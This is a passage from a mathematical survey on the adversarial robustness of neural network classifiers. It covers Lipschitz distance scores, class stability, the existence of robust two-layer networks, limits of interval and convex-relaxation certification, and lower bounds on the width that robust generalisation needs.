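When there is no gap between the classes, a continuous function cannot uniformly approximate the labels to arbitrary accuracy. Let the target be −1 for x < 0.5 and +1 for x ≥ 0.5. If a continuous function f were within less than 1 of this target everywhere, it would be negative to the left of 0.5 and positive at 0.5. But f(0.5) is the limit of the negative values to its left, so it cannot be positive. The smallest possible uniform error is therefore 1, half the height of the jump, and the constant function 0 achieves it. However, the score x − 0.5 classifies every input correctly except x = 0.5, where it is zero. A network within 0.01 of that score classifies every input outside the band from 0.49 to 0.51 correctly.

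It's better to approximate a continuous score with the right sign than to approximate the labels. Liu and Hansen construct such a score for any finite number of classes on a closed, bounded region. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of a different class. The score for class i is h(x) if x belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. The vector of these scores is 1-Lipschitz because h must shrink to zero on the way from one class to another before it can grow again.

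By the universal approximation theorem, some network with one hidden layer computes all these scores with error less than ε/2. Wherever h(x) > ε, the network's score for the correct class is above ε/2 and its other scores are below ε/2, so it correctly classifies every input farther than ε from the true boundary. It is also robust there, because if x lies at distance D from the boundary, any change smaller than D − ε keeps the input on the same side and more than ε from the boundary, where the network is correct. The theorem holds for every continuous activation that isn't a polynomial, but it doesn't specify the width needed.

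Liu and Hansen also describe a different score for the same task, which is constant at (1, 0) on one side of the band and (0, 1) on the other, and changes between these values only inside the band. If the band extends 0.01 to either side of the boundary, this score has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least √2/0.02, or about 71, while the distance score has a constant of 1. The two scores give identical decisions outside the band. Ordinary training compares the network's scores with the labels, which favours scores that are constant outside the band, and Liu and Hansen note that it usually does not produce the distance score.

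### Class stability

Rescaling the score changes margins and slopes but doesn't move the boundary, so Liu and Hansen measure stability from the boundary alone. Their class stability is the integral of h(x) over the region, where h now refers to the classifier under study. *The Price of Robustness*, which relates class stability to network size, instead uses the expected value of h under the data distribution. Multiplying the score by 1,000 changes neither measure.

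Three classifiers on the interval from −1 to 1 illustrate the measure:

- A single step at 0 has h(x) = |x| and class stability 1.
- Flipping the labels of the two points −0.5 and 0.5 lowers the integral to 0.375. (Liu and Hansen give 0.5.)
- A classifier that assigns opposite classes to neighbouring rational and irrational numbers has class stability 0, since inputs of the other class lie arbitrarily close to every point.

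All three functions are discontinuous, so their Lipschitz constants are all infinite and can't be used to distinguish them. These figures leave out the ends of the interval, although the formal definition counts the edge of the region as part of the boundary because it treats everything outside as an extra class.

The spikes also reduce class stability about a hundredfold, even though they change the score by a root-mean-square of only 0.012. If the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 count as class boundaries, the constant target has a class stability of 0.25, the average distance to the nearer end. Adding the 100 spikes lowers it to about 0.0025.

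Liu and Hansen define a second version that ignores sets of zero volume. In this version the two flipped points no longer count, and the classifier with rational and irrational inputs is one of the most stable. The spikes still count, because they have positive width. For this version the paper proves that networks with one hidden layer can come as close as desired to a target's stability and accuracy together. Given a measurable classifier on a closed, bounded region and a finite list of inputs at positive distance from its boundary, some network has the following properties:

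- its class stability is at most ε₁ below the target's;
- it agrees with the target at every listed input;
- it disagrees with the target only on a set of volume less than ε₂.

The proof keeps the target's labels at all inputs at least a small distance ξ from the boundary and fills in the rest with a continuous function. Each input loses at most ξ of its distance to the boundary, so the total loss is at most ξ times the volume of the region. A network close enough to the resulting scores then makes the same decisions wherever the construction kept the labels.

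Class stability has two weaknesses as a measure of robustness. It is an average, so it can be high even when some inputs lie very close to the boundary. If 90% of inputs are at distance 1 from the boundary and 10% are at distance 0.001, the average is still about 0.9. It also ignores correctness, so a high value is desirable only if the classifier is also accurate. Moving the single step from 0 to −0.5 raises class stability from 1 to 1.25, but if the true boundary is at 0, the new classifier is wrong on a quarter of the interval.

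The distance h(x) is hard to compute in practice. Liu and Hansen estimate it on MNIST by running four attack algorithms on four networks and averaging the sizes of the smallest changes found that alter the class. An attack can miss a smaller change, so its result is an upper bound on h(x). The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is a lower bound.

### Matching slopes as well as values

The guarantee (γ − η)/L requires knowing the target, which is unknown in real problems. A user who has only the network must rely on the network's own slope, so it matters whether a network can approximate the target and also have a similarly small slope.

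In 1990, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White extended their universality result to cover a function's slopes as well as its values. If the network's slopes differ from the target's by at most κ, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L + κ, and its own score guarantees a radius of at least (γ − η)/(L + κ). With γ = 1, L = 5, η = 0.25 and κ = 0.5, this radius is 0.75/5.5, or about 0.136, slightly less than 0.15.

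Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, removes the extra κ. On any bounded region, two-layer networks that are themselves L-Lipschitz can come uniformly close to every L-Lipschitz function. The activation can be ReLU or any continuously differentiable function that is not a polynomial. For L = 1, after some rescaling, the proof makes room for small errors in the slope before it introduces any network:

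1. Multiply the target by 1 − η/2. This changes its values by at most η/2 and lowers its steepest slope to 1 − η/2.
2. Replace the result by a smooth function whose slope is at most 1 − η/4. This adds an error of at most η/4.
3. Approximate the smooth function's values to within η/4, and its partial derivatives closely enough to raise the slope by at most η/4.

The errors add up to at most η, and the final slope is at most 1. The network's own Lipschitz constant therefore gives the full guarantee of 0.15 in the running example, if someone can compute that constant.

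Eckstein's theorem also improves on the classical ones because a single width works for every L-Lipschitz target. Limiting a function's slope also limits how often it can make large swings. As a result, on a bounded region, finitely many L-Lipschitz functions come within η/2 of all the others, up to an added constant. Each of these functions can be approximated to within η/2 by a network of some finite width, and the largest of those widths is enough for all L-Lipschitz targets. This proves that such a width exists but does not give its value.

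### What 1-Lipschitz networks can classify

A network with a slope of at most 1 can still separate complicated classes, although it cannot predict numerical values that change faster than its input, as in g(x) = 10x. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that every ordinary feed-forward network has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and that dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions and the same robustness.

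Béthune and colleagues also prove that if two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network separates them without error, no matter how complicated the boundary is. The ideal score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. With this score, the safe radius γ/L equals the true distance to the boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones.

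Requiring f to be 1-Lipschitz limits its margins. If such an f correctly classifies two inputs of different classes that are 2R apart, their margins add up to at most 2R, so the margins cannot both exceed R. In image data, R may be only a small fraction of the range of scores that ordinary networks produce.

The usual loss function works poorly when margins are small. The standard logarithmic loss for a correct score s is log(1 + e^(−τs)), where τ is a scale factor called the temperature that most software sets to 1. At that setting, a score of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and a correct score of 0.1 still gives 0.64, so classifying such an example correctly barely reduces the loss. With τ = 100, the loss for the same correct score is less than 0.0001. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature. With a tuned loss, a small 1-Lipschitz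 network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A very low temperature has the opposite effect. Training then approaches the score with the highest average margin, where misclassified inputs have negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that this score can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. A large average margin, like high class stability, therefore does not guarantee correct decisions.

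These results concern the slope of the whole function. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) explains that computing this slope exactly for a given network is NP-hard, so designers usually bound each layer and multiply the bounds. The product can be much larger than the true slope. For example, the width-2 network f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| − 1 has L = √2, but its first layer can stretch a vector by a factor of 2 and its output layer by √2, so the layer-by-layer bound is 2√2. At the input (4, 0), where the margin is 3 and the true distance to the boundary is 2.12, this bound certifies a distance of only 1.06.

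Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with such limits on every layer cannot represent even the absolute value function without exceeding a total bound of 1. A ReLU unit discards its input on one side of zero, so the layers need larger weights to make up for the loss. Sorting avoids this because it keeps both values. If a hidden layer receives x and −x and outputs them in increasing order, the larger one is |x|, and no layer stretches anything. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves that networks that sort their hidden values in pairs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function within a limit on each layer, provided the number of layers is unrestricted.

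Cohen and colleagues proved that two sorting layers are enough if each one sorts all its values together. A single sorting layer failed in their experiments on a simple surface made of three planes, though they did not prove that it must fail. These results are consistent with Eckstein's theorem for networks with one hidden layer, which limits only the slope of the function as a whole. Under that limit, large weights in different units may cancel, whereas a limit on each layer rules out many of those cancellations. A two-layer ReLU network can therefore have the small slope that robustness requires even when the product of its layer bounds is too large to show it.

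## Does a robust two-layer classifier exist at some finite width, and can its robustness be proved?

If the classes are bounded and a positive distance apart, then for every perturbation radius below R there is a robust two-layer classifier of finite width. Proving that a particular network is robust is harder. The proof method that needs the least computation fails on many robust networks, and whether it succeeds depends on how the units are arranged as well as on the function they compute.

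Goodfellow and colleagues based their case for networks over linear models on one limitation: a linear score cannot be constant near each training point and still take different values at different points. Robustness requires only the right sign throughout each ball, so a linear score is good enough when a wide gap separates the classes. But it already fails on three points. Put 0 in the positive class and −2 and 2 in the negative class. Because 0 is the midpoint, no linear score can classify all three correctly, as in the first width-2 example. The width-2 network

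f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x| and gives the right sign at every input less than 1 away from any of the three points. Here 2R = 2, so this one network is robust at every radius below R.

The argument extends to complicated classes in many dimensions by universal approximation, provided that some continuous target function is robust. The distances to the classes give such a function.

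### A score built from distances

Let A be the positive class and B the negative class, both compact, at distance 2R from each other. Define

g(x) = ½ [dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)],

where dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. For the three points above, g(x) = 1 − |x| between −2 and 2.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by some amount changes its distance to each class by at most that amount, so g is 1-Lipschitz. On A, the distance to A is 0 and the distance to B is at least 2R, so g ≥ R. Similarly, g ≤ −R on B. Some two-layer network f is within η of g on a compact region containing every point within R of either class. Since g has margin at least R and Lipschitz constant at most 1, the bound (γ − η)/L from the previous section guarantees that f is correct for every perturbation smaller than R − η.

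To reach a given radius r < R, it suffices to take η = (R − r)/2. A network with this error exists at some finite width, which depends on the classes, the norm and r. The width does not depend on the number of training examples, because f is correct around every point of A and B, including those outside the training set. If new inputs always come from A and B, the robust test error is zero. As ρ approaches 1, the permitted error shrinks to zero, and the proof gives no bound on how fast the width grows.

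Yang and colleagues use the same function, divided by R, to prove that separated classes always have a perfectly robust classifier. For several classes, they score each class by its distance from the input and predict the class with the smallest score. After a perturbation of size r, the input is at most r from its true class and at least 2R − r from every other class. A network with error at most η in each score therefore still picks the right class if r + η < 2R − r − η, which is again r < R − η.

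The distances in g are measured to the whole classes, not to the training examples. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, but differs from it on any finite sample. The theorem therefore relies on a target that a finite dataset doesn't determine. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows how much this can matter. For any dataset size n, it constructs a family of two-class problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In all of them the label is the sign of one particular coordinate, so a learner can easily find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family and over random training sets of size n. The linear classifier is therefore not robust on average, and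 n examples are not enough to find one that is.

### When the hypotheses fail

The classes must be a positive distance apart, which is a stronger condition than being disjoint. For example, the intervals [−1, 0) and [0, 1] are disjoint, but the distance between them is zero, so no classifier can be robust on both at any positive radius.

The classes must also be bounded. Suppose the positive class is 0, 4, 8, ... and the negative class is 2, 6, 10, .... Then R = 1 and g is a valid zigzag. But a ReLU network of width m with one input has at most m + 1 straight pieces, and each piece changes sign at most once, so a network of any finite width fails from some point onward.

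The first hypothesis fails if the same input can occur with either label, because the distance between the classes is then zero. Yang and colleagues discuss an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have low robust accuracy in ℓ∞. One coordinate equals the label except for occasional flips, and the others come from two normal distributions with different means. Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so the two classes overlap everywhere and R = 0.

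Even if noise puts a share ε of inputs too close to the other class, the theorem still applies to compact sets that contain the rest, and the robust test error is at most ε.

Robustness guarantees also depend on the norm. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) analyse the case where the separation is an ℓ2 distance but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. A change of r in every coordinate has ℓ2 size r√d, so a guarantee for every dataset with that separation requires r < R/√d. For small colour images √d is about 55, so even a large ℓ2 separation may guarantee very little robustness in ℓ∞.

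Yang and colleagues measured their separations in ℓ∞, so these need no such correction. Restricted ImageNet, the last collection in the table, contains photographs from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large public image collection. All distances are between images of different classes.

| Collection | Usual radius r | Closest training pair (2R) | Closest test image to a training image | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
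| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figures again exclude the three bad examples, and the Restricted ImageNet figures exclude three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. Because R depends only on the closest pair, one duplicate with conflicting labels makes it zero.

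For CIFAR-10, the theorem calls for a network within R − r = 0.075 of the distance score. The measurements cover only finite samples of the classes, but the test set suggests that few new images would fall very close to another class. None of its 10,000 images is within 0.220 of a training image from another class, and the chance of that result would be less than 5% if more than 3 in 10,000 new images were that close. Yang and colleagues also cite work that estimates a lower bound on the robust test error of any classifier on standard image collections. The bound is zero at the usual radii.

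### Choosing the size before the data

In the theorem, the classes are given first and the width is chosen afterwards. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, consider the opposite order, where the width and depth are fixed before a large amount of data is gathered. They prove that for some classification problems every accurate network of the fixed size is unstable, although a larger network is accurate and stable on the same data.

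The labels in their construction depend only on the first coordinate x₁. The label is 1 if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, where a is a constant between ½ and 1. With a = 1, inputs with x₁ between ½ and 1 have label 0, those between ⅓ and ½ have label 1, those between ¼ and ⅓ have label 0, and so on. These intervals become arbitrarily narrow as x₁ approaches 0.

The data contain a shortcut. Each possible example lies inside one stripe, and its second coordinate is a small number s if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. The single hidden unit ReLU(x₂/s) therefore outputs the exact label of every training and validation example. But an attacker can make the unit output 0 for every example by setting the second coordinate to 0, a change of at most s that doesn't affect the true label.

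No choice of weights lets a network of the same width avoid these errors, so adversarial training can't help. After the erasure, all the examples lie on one line with alternating labels. Along that line, the output of a two-layer ReLU network of width m has at most m + 1 linear pieces. If the data cover 3q(m + 1) successive stripes, some piece covers at least 3q of them. The predicted class can change at most once within a piece, so the network gets at least q of those stripes wrong. Errors on examples with label 0 are ordinary mistakes, because their second coordinate was already 0, while errors on examples with label 1 are adversarial.

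The theorem has several conditions:

- The activation is ReLU, although the paper notes that similar proofs work for some of its variants.
- The distributions are special ones of the kind just described, and s must be smaller than the attacker's budget.
- For a two-layer network, the number of training and validation examples together must be at least C·(q(m + 1))^(3/2), where C is an unspecified constant. With 60,000 examples and C = 1, this covers widths up to about 1,500 and leaves wider networks out.
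- The larger stable network is guaranteed only up to a radius of (Cn/p)^(−4), where n is the size of the larger of the two datasets and p is the permitted probability of failure. For n = 1,000, p = ½ and C = 1, that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stable network's dimensions must vary with the data. This is true for their stripes, which come arbitrarily close together. The labelling as a whole therefore has R = 0, and each new example may fall in a stripe that needs another fold. But if the classes are compact and a positive distance apart, one finite width works for samples of any size. Image data meet this condition if the separations in the table reflect the classes themselves.

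The extra size can come from depth instead of width. Egosi and colleagues prove that deep ReLU networks of width d + 6, or d + 4 in ℓ∞, can robustly memorize any separated dataset at every permitted radius. For small colour images, the ℓ∞ width is 3,076 regardless of the number of examples, but the depth grows in proportion to n·d.

In a second theorem, Bastounis and colleagues prove that some networks exist as near-optimal solutions to standard training problems, but that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute them with probability better than ½. This limit does not come from local minima, and a faster computer would not remove it.

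### Interval bound propagation

Testing perturbations one at a time can't prove that a trained network is robust around a particular input, because the ball around that input contains infinitely many. Exact verification is NP-hard, so practical methods usually compute a range that is certain to contain every output but may be too wide to prove robustness.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with an interval for each input coordinate, which together form a box, and pushes the intervals through the network one operation at a time:

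- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- λ·[a, b] = [λa, λb] for λ ≥ 0
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, and boxes can cover a ball in any other norm. If the final interval contains only positive numbers, this proves that the network is positive on the whole ball. If the interval contains zero, the network may still be robust.

The method gives exact bounds for a single unit. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a logistic unit applied to x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The sum lies between 0.3 and 1.5, so the output lies between 0.57 and 0.82, and it reaches both values. The bounds can be too wide when the same input is used twice. If x lies in [0, 1], the rules give x − x the interval [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

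The same thing happens in the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the ball from −r to r, each unit has the interval [0, r], so the output has the interval [1 − 2r, 1], while its true range is [1 − r, 1]. The interval is too wide because the rules allow both units to equal r at once, but at most one can be positive. The network is robust around 0 at every radius below 1, but we can prove this with intervals only for radii below ½.

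Another network makes identical decisions:

−1 + ReLU(x + 2) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2).

It even computes the same values between −2 and 2. Around 0 its interval is [1 − 3r, 1 + r], which proves robustness only for r < ⅓, and around 2 the proof fails when r ≥ ¼. The provable radius therefore depends on a network's weights, not only on its decisions. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks for a ramp that falls from 1 to 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the first network's interval bounds are 0 and 1.5, while the second's are exact, 0 and 1.

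### Networks built for interval proofs

When Baader and colleagues wrote, the best interval-trained classifier for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a provable robust accuracy of 32.04% and an ordinary accuracy of 49.49%, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95%. They asked whether interval proofs had hit a fundamental limit, and proved that expressive power isn't the limit. For every continuous function g on a compact region and every η > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within η of the true minimum and maximum of g on that box. Ordinary universal approximation is the special case in which each box is a single point.

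We can apply this to the distance score g, with distances in ℓ∞. On a ball of radius r around a point of A, g is at least R − r, so the network's lower interval bound is at least R − r − η. This bound is positive when η < R − r, so for every radius r below R, some finite network is robust at that radius and interval analysis can prove it.

The construction cuts the range of g into horizontal slices of height η/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where g is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. The subnetwork adds up bumps placed on a fine grid, each equal to 1 on a box and falling to 0 before it reaches the next grid points. A final ReLU step clips the sum at 1, so an uncertain slice can't widen the bounds by more than its own height. Only the two slices at the top of the true range and the two at the bottom can add spurious error, so this error is at most η at each end.

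This construction needs more than one hidden layer because it clips the sum of the bumps after adding them. A bump in d dimensions must also be 0 whenever any coordinate is out of range. Baader and colleagues ensure this by taking the minimum of 2d ramps, two at a time, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of d.

Wang and colleagues build the bumps with fewer layers and extend the theorem to "squashable" activations, which can be used to build a non-decreasing function with a finite limit at each end. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. By their count, a ReLU bump needs 4d + 2 units in 4 layers, while the earlier version needs 10d − 3 units in 3 + log₂ d layers. For small colour images, this is 12,290 units instead of 30,717, and 4 layers instead of about 15. If the activation already has these limits, as the logistic function does, the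 complete network has three hidden layers.

The main problem is that the construction needs too many bumps to be practical. On CIFAR-10, η = 0.07 requires a grid spacing of 0.035, which gives 29 cells along each of 3,072 coordinates, or about 10⁴⁴⁹² cells in total.

Wang and colleagues prove that a smarter construction can't be efficient in general unless P = NP. Their proof uses a reduction from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. For a chosen η below ½, they turn any formula into a network with outputs between 0 and 1 whose largest output exceeds ½ + η if the formula is satisfiable and is at most ½ − η if not. At η = ½ the problem is trivial, since one can always answer "½". If a fast method could convert every network into an equivalent one of manageable size with interval bounds accurate to within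 η, one interval pass over the whole cube would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. So unless P = NP, even someone who already has a robust network has no efficient general way to make its robustness provable by intervals.

### What intervals cannot prove

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that no ReLU network of any width or depth has interval proofs of robustness around the three points −2, 0 and 2 at all radii below 1. A network that is robust at all those radii changes sign at −1 and 1, so it must be zero there. By their main theorem, whenever a network takes the same value at two inputs, there is a smaller box strictly between them for which the output range computed by interval analysis includes that value. Here the value is 0, so the interval proof around 0 fails at some radius below 1.

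This is compatible with the theorem of Baader and colleagues because the network can depend on the radius. For each radius below 1, some network has an interval proof at that radius, though no single network has interval proofs at all of them. In practice one picks the radius first, so the loss can be as small as one likes. I think Mirman and colleagues' claim that interval-provable networks cannot classify non-trivial datasets is too strong.

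Their result for one hidden layer is stronger, because it holds at a fixed radius. Suppose the points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, so that R = 1 and ρ = r. Interval analysis cannot prove any two-layer ReLU network, however wide, robust at radius r around ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more of these points. The threshold is 9 points at r = ½ and 13 at r = ¼. Yet for any n points on a line, the same paper constructs a two-layer network of width 3n that is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between them. The network is a sum of tent-shaped functions, one per point.

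This is because a ReLU unit, once active, stays active all the way to one end of the line. Around a point where no unit switches on or off, the interval has half-width r times the sum of |aₖwₖ| over the active units. Each change of label requires a change of slope, which requires more units. The contributions of these units to the slope cancel, but their contributions to the interval's width add up. Using some units that face left and some that face right only splits this accumulation between the two ends.

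However, the definition behind the theorem contains a condition that is easy to miss: the network's score must be exactly 1 or −1 at every data point. Without it the limit disappears. Consider

f(x) = −1 + 2 ReLU(x + 1) − 8 ReLU(x − 1) + 24 ReLU(x − 3) − 72 ReLU(x − 5) + …

with each new output weight −3 times the one before, after the first two. Its scores at 0, 2, 4 and 6 are 1, −3, 9 and −27. At 4 the active output weights have absolute values 2, 8 and 24, so the interval at r = ¼ is 9 ± 8.5, and it stays positive. The same is true at every later point, because the score and the accumulated width both roughly triple. This network has one unit per point and an interval proof at r = ¼ for any number of points, including 13. If the scores grow by a factor t at each step instead of 3, the provable radius is at least ((t − 1)/(t + 1))², which comes as close to 1 as desired.

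This requires a score of 531,441 at the thirteenth point and a correspondingly steep slope. So the theorem is about two-layer networks with scores of a fixed size, which is roughly what ordinary training on labels of 1 and −1 aims for. It doesn't show that one hidden layer rules out interval proofs.

### Tighter relaxations

Interval bounds don't record how a unit's output depends on the input. Newer methods keep some of that information by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the common ones. If the input v to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle relaxation replaces the unit with the triangle bounded by the lines 0, v and u(v − l)/(u − l). DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower lines.

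In the three-point example, the upper line gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (r − x)/2 on the ball from −r to r. Adding these cancels x and leaves r, so the lower bound on 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is 1 − r, which is exact. Around −2 and 2 no unit changes state, so linear bounds are exact there too. Linear bounds therefore prove this one width-2 network robust at every radius below 1, which intervals can't do for any network.

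The limit for alternating points also disappears, even when the scores must be exactly 1 and −1. A network can keep the score constant within r of each point and change it only in the gaps, using two units per gap. Every unit is then either off or linear inside each ball, so linear bounds on the units add without loss.

Some functions are harder, especially those with more than one input. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box under any relaxation that treats units one at a time. For example, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) has a true maximum of 1 on the unit square, but intervals give an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the unit by (x − y + 1)/2 and the whole expression by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). This result again rules out only exact bounds on every box. The approximate theorem of Baader,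 Mirman and Vechev still holds for these relaxations because they are at least as tight as intervals.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several units of a layer jointly, and with them a network with a single hidden layer can express any piecewise linear function of one variable with exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they, too, are incomplete in general, no matter how much computation they use. It also shows that this can be overcome by rewriting the network as an equivalent one or by splitting the input region into convex pieces. For max(x, y), one split along the line x = y is enough, because the function equals x on one side and y on the other, and both are at most 1.

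A multi-neuron relaxation of a two-layer network loses precision only when it doesn't treat all the units jointly. To treat them jointly, the relaxation uses the convex hull of the input and all m units, which is the smallest convex set that contains all their possible joint values. The output is a linear function of those values, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so the resulting bound is exact. However, the hull is hard to compute because it can have exponentially many faces when the layer is wide.

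Tighter bounds have not automatically produced better classifiers. Certified training adjusts a network's weights to improve the provable bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues report that the leading methods of 2023 were all based on intervals, although intervals push the network toward simple functions and reduce its ordinary accuracy. They cite evidence that tighter relaxations make the optimisation problem in training harder, and they suspect that these relaxations would allow better networks if someone could solve it.

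## How wide must the network be to stay robust on inputs it has not seen?

If we know only that two classes lie a distance 2R apart, the width needed for robustness on new inputs can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. Classes with a simple shape need far less width. For example, a network with 4,800 hidden units can robustly separate two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions.

### Counting cells

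If the inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube and the target g is L-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, we can divide the cube into (L/2η)^d cells of side 2η/L. Every point of a cell is within η/L of its centre, so g stays within η of its value at the centre. One number per cell is therefore enough to describe g to within η everywhere. With L = 10 and η = 0.1, this gives the 50 steps of the earlier staircase when d = 1, but 125,000 cells when d = 3 and about 10¹⁷ when d = 10.

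For an arbitrary g, no method can do much better. A target g can have a pyramid of slope L in each cell, pointing either up or down. If the cells are slightly wider than 2η/L, each pyramid is slightly taller than η, so a network within η of g has the same sign as g at every centre. With N cells there are 2^N such targets, and networks of the chosen width must be able to produce all 2^N sign patterns. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, so here it must be at least N. For two-layer ReLU networks with p parameters, it is at most about p log p, so p must be nearly as large as N. Each unit has only d + 2 parameters, so the width must also grow like (L/η)^d, apart from much smaller factors.

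For separated classes, the distance score has L = 1 and the permitted error is just under R − r, which gives (1/(2(R − r)))^d cells. Halving both R and r multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. Dividing the score by R makes its margin 1, with L = 1/R and a permitted error of 1 − ρ. A narrower gap between the classes then makes the target steeper, and a larger ρ reduces the permitted error.

The separations that Yang and colleagues measured give R − r ≈ 0.27 for MNIST and 0.075 for CIFAR-10. MNIST then needs two cells along each of its 784 coordinates, or about 10²³⁶ in total, and CIFAR-10 needs seven along each of its 3,072, or about 10²⁵⁹⁶. No computer could store networks this large. But these counts are for approximating an arbitrary function over the whole cube, and a classifier only needs the right sign near the data.

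### Arbitrary classes

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the exponential growth remains even when the network only needs to get the sign right. The paper counts parameters instead of units and allows any number of layers. Place a grid of points with spacing 2R in the unit cube of dimension d. However we label these points, the two classes are at least 2R apart. A family of networks that can classify the points correctly under every labeling must therefore have a VC dimension of about (1/(2R))^d or more.

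The resulting bound is about (1/2R)^(d/2) parameters. The exponent is halved because a network with p parameters and unrestricted depth can have a VC dimension of about p². For two-layer networks the VC dimension is at most about p log p, so the same argument gives nearly (1/2R)^d.

This argument does not involve perturbations. It shows that some separated classes require exponentially wide networks even for ordinary accuracy, yet trained networks classify real images accurately. To explain a lack of robustness, we need classes that are easy to classify accurately but hard to classify robustly.

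### When accuracy is easy and robustness is hard

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs two problems of this kind. In the first, the label is 1 or −1, and each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The sign of the sum of the coordinates is an accurate linear classifier when d is large. With d = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by ½ can shift the sum by 50,000. Every linear classifier fails under this attack on more than a tenth of inputs. The safest choice is to use a single coordinate, since the attack can't change its sign, but that classifier is wrong 49% of the time even without an attack.

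Rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. A two-layer network can do this with two ReLU units per coordinate, because

2 ReLU(t + ½) − 2 ReLU(t − ½) − 1

equals −1 for t ≤ −½ and 1 for t ≥ ½. Robustness therefore costs a width of 2d, which is more than a linear classifier needs but still modest.

Nakkiran's second problem is much harder. The input is a string of bits z and one extra coordinate, which equals r if the label g(z) is 1, and 0 otherwise. Reading the extra coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker with budget r can erase it, and then the classifier has to compute g from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a g for which any program needs exponential time to predict noticeably better than guessing. Most random functions have this property. A network's running time is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a robust network must be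 exponentially large. Nakkiran concedes that such a g is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests using one that is hard only for networks of a particular size.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result by counting parameters. In their construction, each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes one of K evenly spaced values, where K is 1/(2R) rounded down. The resulting N = K^(d−1) points have arbitrary labels, and the last coordinate is ½ + s for one class and ½ − s for the other. The plane where the last coordinate is ½ separates the classes, so an efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier with ordinary error β from about d/β² examples. But if r is at least s, an attacker can set the last coordinate to ½ at every point, so a robust network has to reproduce the arbitrary labels from the first d − 1 coordinates alone.

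The result also covers networks that make some mistakes. Suppose that, for every labelling, some network in the family classifies 90% of the points correctly. Li and colleagues count over all labellings to find a set of N/2 points on which these networks produce at least 1.26^N different labellings, so the family's VC dimension is at least 0.05N. Unless the number of parameters is exponential in d, there is therefore a labelling for which every network in the family has a robust error above 10% when all the points are equally likely. The offset s can be as small as we like, so the theorem applies at every ratio ρ above zero.

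Here a label gives no information about the labels of neighbouring grid points, so a robust classifier is essentially a table with one entry per point. Li and colleagues conjecture that the limited expressive power of practical networks also explains their low robust accuracy on real data. The theorem shows this is possible, but it is weak evidence about photographs, whose labels aren't arbitrary and which, as Nakkiran points out, people seem to classify robustly.

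### Training examples and low-dimensional data

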